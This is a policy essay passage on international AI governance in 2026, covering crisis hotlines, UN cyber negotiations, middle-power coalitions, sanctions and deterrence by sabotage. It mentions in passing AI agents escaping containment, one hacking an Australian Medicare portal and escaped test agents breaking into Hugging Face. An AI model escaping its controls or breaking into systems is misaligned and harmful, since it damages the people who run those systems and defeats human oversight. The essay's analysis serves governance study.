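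If the alert came from Beijing, the existing lines might not help much. Elmgren and Koh note that the US-China defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice before a call. The two countries announced a presidential line in April 1998, according to War on the Rocks, but calls went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after an air collision in 2001. Chinese leaders may not have wanted to talk, or nobody who heard the phone may have had permission to answer, and the caller could not tell which.

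### Whether a crisis would supply what is missing

Some people will think all this preparation unnecessary because a frightened government will find the money, overrule its ministries and recruit the experts. There is good evidence for this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Trump's administration became interested in talking to China within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an urgent review and said its findings would shape planned AI legislation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

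But the hotline came too late for the crisis that prompted it, in October 1962, when a message from Khrushchev to Kennedy could take about half a day to arrive and be decoded. Albanese's review will not shorten the delay in September, either. An AI agent can do damage within hours, so a government may have to handle the first emergency with whatever it already has.

Some of the missing parts also take a long time to build, even for a frightened government. The containment failures became public in July 2026, but on 12 November the White House task force was still discussing national standards for reporting such incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A US law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks was due to expire the following month.

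The UN's cyber negotiations are another reason not to rely on a crisis to produce agreement. Governments convened the first group of experts in 2004, and it failed to agree on a report. The eleven voluntary norms came in 2015. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England, and the next month another UN expert group broke up because its members could not agree about self-defence and the laws of war. The General Assembly set up two competing groups in 2018, and both reaffirmed the norms in 2021.

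Governments took more than a decade to set up even a directory of each other's cyber security contacts. *Global intergovernmental points of contact directory* (UNIDIR, 2026) traces it to expert reports of 2013 and 2015. Governments agreed to create the directory in 2022 and launched it in 2024, but according to UNIDIR, many participating countries had still not finished naming their contacts. A permanent UN body on cyber security followed in July 2025, after four years of effort by the last working group alone (Meyer, 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). It held its first full session in July 2026, 22 years after the first experts met (EU Cyber Direct, *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*).

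Supporters of the objection can fairly reply that these talks were slow mainly because Russia, China and the West wanted different things, and that more experts would not have settled an argument about the laws of war. Capacity can also go to waste without political will, as it did when calls to Beijing went unanswered. Governments therefore have good reason not to spend heavily on an inspectorate that no major power has agreed to admit. But this should not delay naming a duty officer, testing the telephone and drafting a reply, which a government can do for very little money whatever its rivals want.

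In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue for starting early, with regular meetings on a narrow subject, modeled on the two countries' existing consultations about safety at sea. One reason to start early is that reaching agreement can take years. Ruhl (2024) proposed a hotline in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* more than two years before the presidents agreed on one.

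Technical capacity may sometimes create political will as well. AISI shared its results on GPT-6.2 Astra with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before he called on 30 November for nations to keep AI under human control, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. He had probably planned to say something similar anyway, but a prime minister without such an institute would have learned what the model could do only from its developer or from an attack.

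## Who must take part, and what would keep them in

Governments that can negotiate must still decide whom to invite. A small group can agree quickly, but developers may then move to countries outside the agreement, and most of the people AI affects will have had no say in it. Including more governments reduces both problems, but each one brings its own demands.

How many countries must take part depends a good deal on what the agreement covers. A limit on frontier training needs only the countries that have the necessary chips or could soon get them. Incident warnings need nearly every country, because AI agents might run or break into systems almost anywhere.

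### Two powers, a coalition without them, or everyone

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty leaves the decisions to the United States and China at first, because an agreement with few parties can respond faster. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a larger group made up of the NATO countries and China. That group still leaves out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which are central to making AI chips.

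The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began as a bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union, which submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. Other governments then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, so a bargain between two powers can grow into a much wider agreement. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

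A coalition can also start without the great powers. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although the United States, China and Russia stayed out. But Finland, which helped launch the Call for Control, left the mine treaty in January 2026 because it feared Russia. Members may leave a treaty, even after many years, if a neighbour they fear has not joined.

The members of an AI coalition also build few frontier models. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024 and the rest of the world released 13. Coalition members would therefore mostly have to change what foreign companies do, whereas countries that joined the mine ban could destroy their own mines.

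A UN body would include everyone, but might accomplish little if everyone had to agree. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia told the Security Council in September that states should set their own controls on AI and that dialogue must rest on consensus. Wide membership need not give every state a veto. IPS Journal describes how members of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention approve assessments of one another by "consensus minus one", so a country cannot single-handedly block criticism of itself. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, which is how it appointed its scientific panel over American objections. It can create a body the same way, though without the power to make the United States obey it.

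| Members | What they could settle fairly soon | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Warnings to each other; limits on their own developers, if they wanted them | Chip suppliers, and victims and rented servers in other countries |
| A coalition without either | Common conditions for selling models; shared testing | Most frontier laboratories |
| All UN members | Shared definitions, incident reports and help for regulators | Any duty that a great power refuses |

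### Who has a voice now

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) counted the countries that had taken part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations, and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none, including 48 of 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every country in the Western group had joined at least one.

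Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, but only G7 members could have done so, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. The count of 118 is more informative because it does not depend on whether that statement is included.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) still put the number of countries without a meaningful voice at over 100. Formal participation has widened since. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that 91 countries and international organisations had joined the declaration by late February 2026, with Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala among the latest. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), ten African and twelve Asian countries were among the 29 founders of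 the Chinese-led organisation WAICO. All UN members can attend the Global Dialogue.

Taking part matters most while governments are still writing the text. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) notes that Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council of Europe's AI committee only in 2025, after it had finished its convention. No African state had helped negotiate the convention. By contrast, many governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but it is non-binding (Fortune, 2026).

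### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency that month, convened it. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the fifteen members.

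Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman wanted common methods of measuring what models can do, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share information about new threats. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes Altman as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Three of the four invited speakers at the meeting ran American AI companies.

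The main criticism of the meeting concerned that guest list. IPS Journal complained that, apart from member countries' representatives, the speakers included no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society. France could have invited the scientific panel's other co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. IPS Journal also objected that the briefing left out AI's effects on work, although people already feel them.

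Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries should not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. She also warned against reproducing the economic imbalances of earlier decades. The exception for member countries therefore let the Council hear this argument, but only from a government, and after France had chosen the subject and the experts.

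The Council was perhaps the wrong place to discuss jobs. Its mandate is peace and security, and many members said it should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. It attracts people who want firm rules because its decisions can bind every UN member. But any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and one of them, the United States, opposes global governance of AI.

The Council returned to new technology in November with an open debate, where countries outside the Council can also speak. Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reported that Pakistan asked for all UN members, including developing countries, to take part in developing technologies that matter to everyone. Saudi Arabia, which is not on the Council, asked for help building expertise, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*.

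### Why access and jobs rank beside catastrophe

In the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. Many worried about who would benefit. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize warned that badly governed AI could displace workers and leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules from elsewhere. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of companies of running a race without ethical limits and bypassing the UN, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

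For many of these governments, missing out on AI is a more immediate danger than losing control of it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. Almost half the world's data centres are in the United States. Developers train leading models mostly on data from richer countries, so the models often fit local languages and conditions badly.

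Nobody knows how much these countries stand to gain. The World Bank says AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they act fast on electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that, under the right conditions, AI could enlarge Sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4% over ten years, roughly its growth in a normal year. A finance minister who accepts the World Bank's view has much more reason to resist anything that delays access than one who accepts the IMF's.

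Job losses could also hurt these countries more than the United States. The policy writer Anton Leicht explains in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that if AI replaces workers in a country with frontier developers, the government can tax the companies and support the unemployed. In other countries, the wages disappear and much of the money goes to a company abroad. Leicht is writing about middle powers, but the argument applies at least as strongly to Kenya or Bangladesh.

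The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 reflects these priorities. According to Okolo and Raji, it lists unemployment and unequal access among the structural risks, and also covers pollution, water use, disinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. African governments also pay attention to dangerous models. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

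Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on African development, argues in Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* that these governments should ask for several things in return for joining: money and training for regulators, a formal voice for countries without frontier laboratories, mandatory incident reports, and independent evaluators with real access to models. The UN advisory body had already recommended a global fund for AI and a network to train officials and researchers.

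Rich countries could grant most of this without making anyone less safe. A trained regulator in Nairobi, for example, would make incident warnings more reliable for everyone. Access to the most capable models is harder to grant, because a model that helps a hospital may also help a hacker. China has been quicker to offer help. President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A safety agreement that offered poorer countries only duties would compare badly with WAICO.

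### What middle powers could demand

Most of the governments behind the Call for Control are middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI. Any one of them can do little alone. A policy adviser said at a meeting in Ottawa that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

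PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan for middle powers to act together, which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed in October 2026. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, the EU's members and others would make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and set up a common system for monitoring incidents.

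An example with invented numbers shows why combining markets helps. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year worldwide, including 30 from the coalition. Testing and audits cost it 2 a year, and launch delays cost another 3 in lost sales. Complying would cost it less than losing the 30, so it complies. If a single country that brought in only 1 made the same demand, the developer would lose less by leaving.

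Audits could also cover conduct that ordinary product rules don't. The American drug regulator inspects foreign factories and can block the products of a manufacturer that refuses inspection. Similarly, a coalition could ask how a company contains its internal tests, including tests of models it never sells. No single middle power could easily insist on that, but the EU and India together might.

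The coalition has few laws with which to enforce its conditions. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are legally binding, and outside the EU no jurisdiction in their sample requires developers to evaluate their models. Nearly all the evaluation bodies they found lack the power to act on their own results. LaForge and Orr's plan would therefore require new laws in most of the countries they name.

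It is also uncertain how far the benefits would spread. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that companies can sell the same model everywhere but give full safety documents only to Europeans, because extra paperwork costs little. Others reply that safety measures built into the model will protect users in every country. The coalition would therefore help outsiders more by requiring companies to test models and fix the faults they find than by requiring documents.

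A company could respond by withholding its newest model or offering a weaker one, as some have done in Europe. The members' businesses would then fall behind competitors, and people defending hospitals and banks could lose the best tools for finding security flaws. A Chinese developer might take the customers, unless the coalition held it to the same conditions.

Leicht expects companies to ask Washington for help, which is cheaper than leaving. Canada's experience supports him. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Middle powers have occasionally done better. According to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*, Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland but gave up his demand for ownership after European leaders prepared trade measures of their own and the markets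 fell. The article gives more examples of feebleness than of defiance.

Each member would also be tempted to admit a new model while the others insisted on tests. If Japan did this, Japanese companies would get the model first, and Japan would still benefit if the testers found faults. If several members did this, the developer would have little reason to accept the tests. Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) predicts that middle powers will form shifting groups instead of a steady front, because their interests and values differ so much.

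Guaranteed access to frontier models is also the first priority of many middle powers, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. A government that badly needs a product cannot easily threaten to ban it. Leicht thinks these countries should stop trying to influence frontier development and instead protect themselves from misuse and economic harm. He underestimates the parts of LaForge and Orr's plan that don't need any company's consent. A group of institutes can test any model on sale by paying for it like other customers, and their governments can share the results.

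### Shared benefits

Members have a reason to stay if they would lose something by leaving. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is the best precedent. In 1990 its members agreed on a fund through which richer countries would pay for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An AI agreement could similarly pay for regulators, computing power and access to models.

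A government that has received a model's files can keep them after leaving the agreement. If it uses the model through a supplier's servers instead, the supplier can end the service. But members then have to rely on the supplier's good behaviour, and Washington's order of June 2026, which cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models without warning, gives them reason to worry. The main danger in sharing AI is spreading abilities that someone will misuse, so help with regulation, hospitals and power supply seems a safer place to start than the strongest models.

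### Loss of markets or chips

The Montreal Protocol also barred its members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a manufacturer could not escape the limits by moving abroad and selling back to them. An AI agreement could similarly close its members' markets to developers from countries outside it. This would be harder to enforce, because a customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned gas but would struggle to find out which model wrote a piece of software.

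Withholding chips would be more painful, and it has a Cold War precedent. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated controls on advanced exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee, CoCom. The controls slowed Soviet access to Western technology, but in the 1980s companies in two member countries, Japan and Norway, sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Every country in a chip embargo would likewise have companies that would profit from breaking it.

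Chip suppliers could in theory use this threat against the United States too. Leicht thinks it would be "economically suicidal", and Taiwan also depends on American military support, but desperate countries might try it anyway. Forethought instead suggests a bargain in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier AI.

### Sanctions

Governments can punish a violator more broadly by freezing its assets, cutting off its banks or refusing to buy its oil. Sanctions helped bring Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. The United States, which faced no comparable pressure to stay in the deal, left it three years later, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

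An AI agreement would be hardest to enforce against the countries that matter most. The United States and China can veto UN sanctions against themselves, and few countries could afford to impose their own. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* concludes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That is a weak constraint on a government that sees withdrawal as keeping a promise to its voters. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump took the United States out of an international deal for a 15% minimum corporate tax.

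Sanctions against smaller states can be too harsh and still fail. North Korea has been under sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 and has kept building weapons, while ordinary people have suffered much of the harm. Once a government has lost its trade, the threat of more sanctions gives it little reason to keep its other commitments.

### Threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a harsher kind of deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. They might begin by covertly sabotaging a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Because rivals already have these means, the threat could restrain a state even without a treaty.

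The name recalls nuclear deterrence, in which nuclear powers threaten to strike back after an attack. Here the rival has to attack first, before the project succeeds, so it must judge from outside when a large training run has become a bid for dominance. It risks attacking a country that was doing nothing unusual, or waiting so long that the developer may have already copied the finished model elsewhere.

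Nuclear history offers precedents for enforcement, but they are not very reassuring. Around 2010, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran replaced. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing an AI ban by force, and argues that governments should announce such threats clearly to avoid miscalculation. The attacks may have set Iran's programme back, but within two weeks of the strike Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, and its rivals lost sight of part of the programme.

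Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, especially if the armed forces also used the site. Fear of attack would also encourage governments to hide their computing or spread it over many places, which would make an agreement harder to verify. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend placing data centres far from cities. That would save lives in a strike, but it might make leaders more willing to order one.

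Forethought suggests that allies could use the same threat to enforce the chip bargain. They would hold kill switches for American data centres and destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access to its AI. Forethought sees this as a much later step, for when the world understands the strategic importance of AGI. Washington might doubt the threat, because carrying it out would destroy the service the allies wanted back.

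Accidents make any threat of sabotage more dangerous. If the United States and China were openly threatening to disable each other's AI projects, and escaped test agents like those that broke into Hugging Face damaged a Chinese data centre, China would have good reason to think that the United States had carried out its threat.
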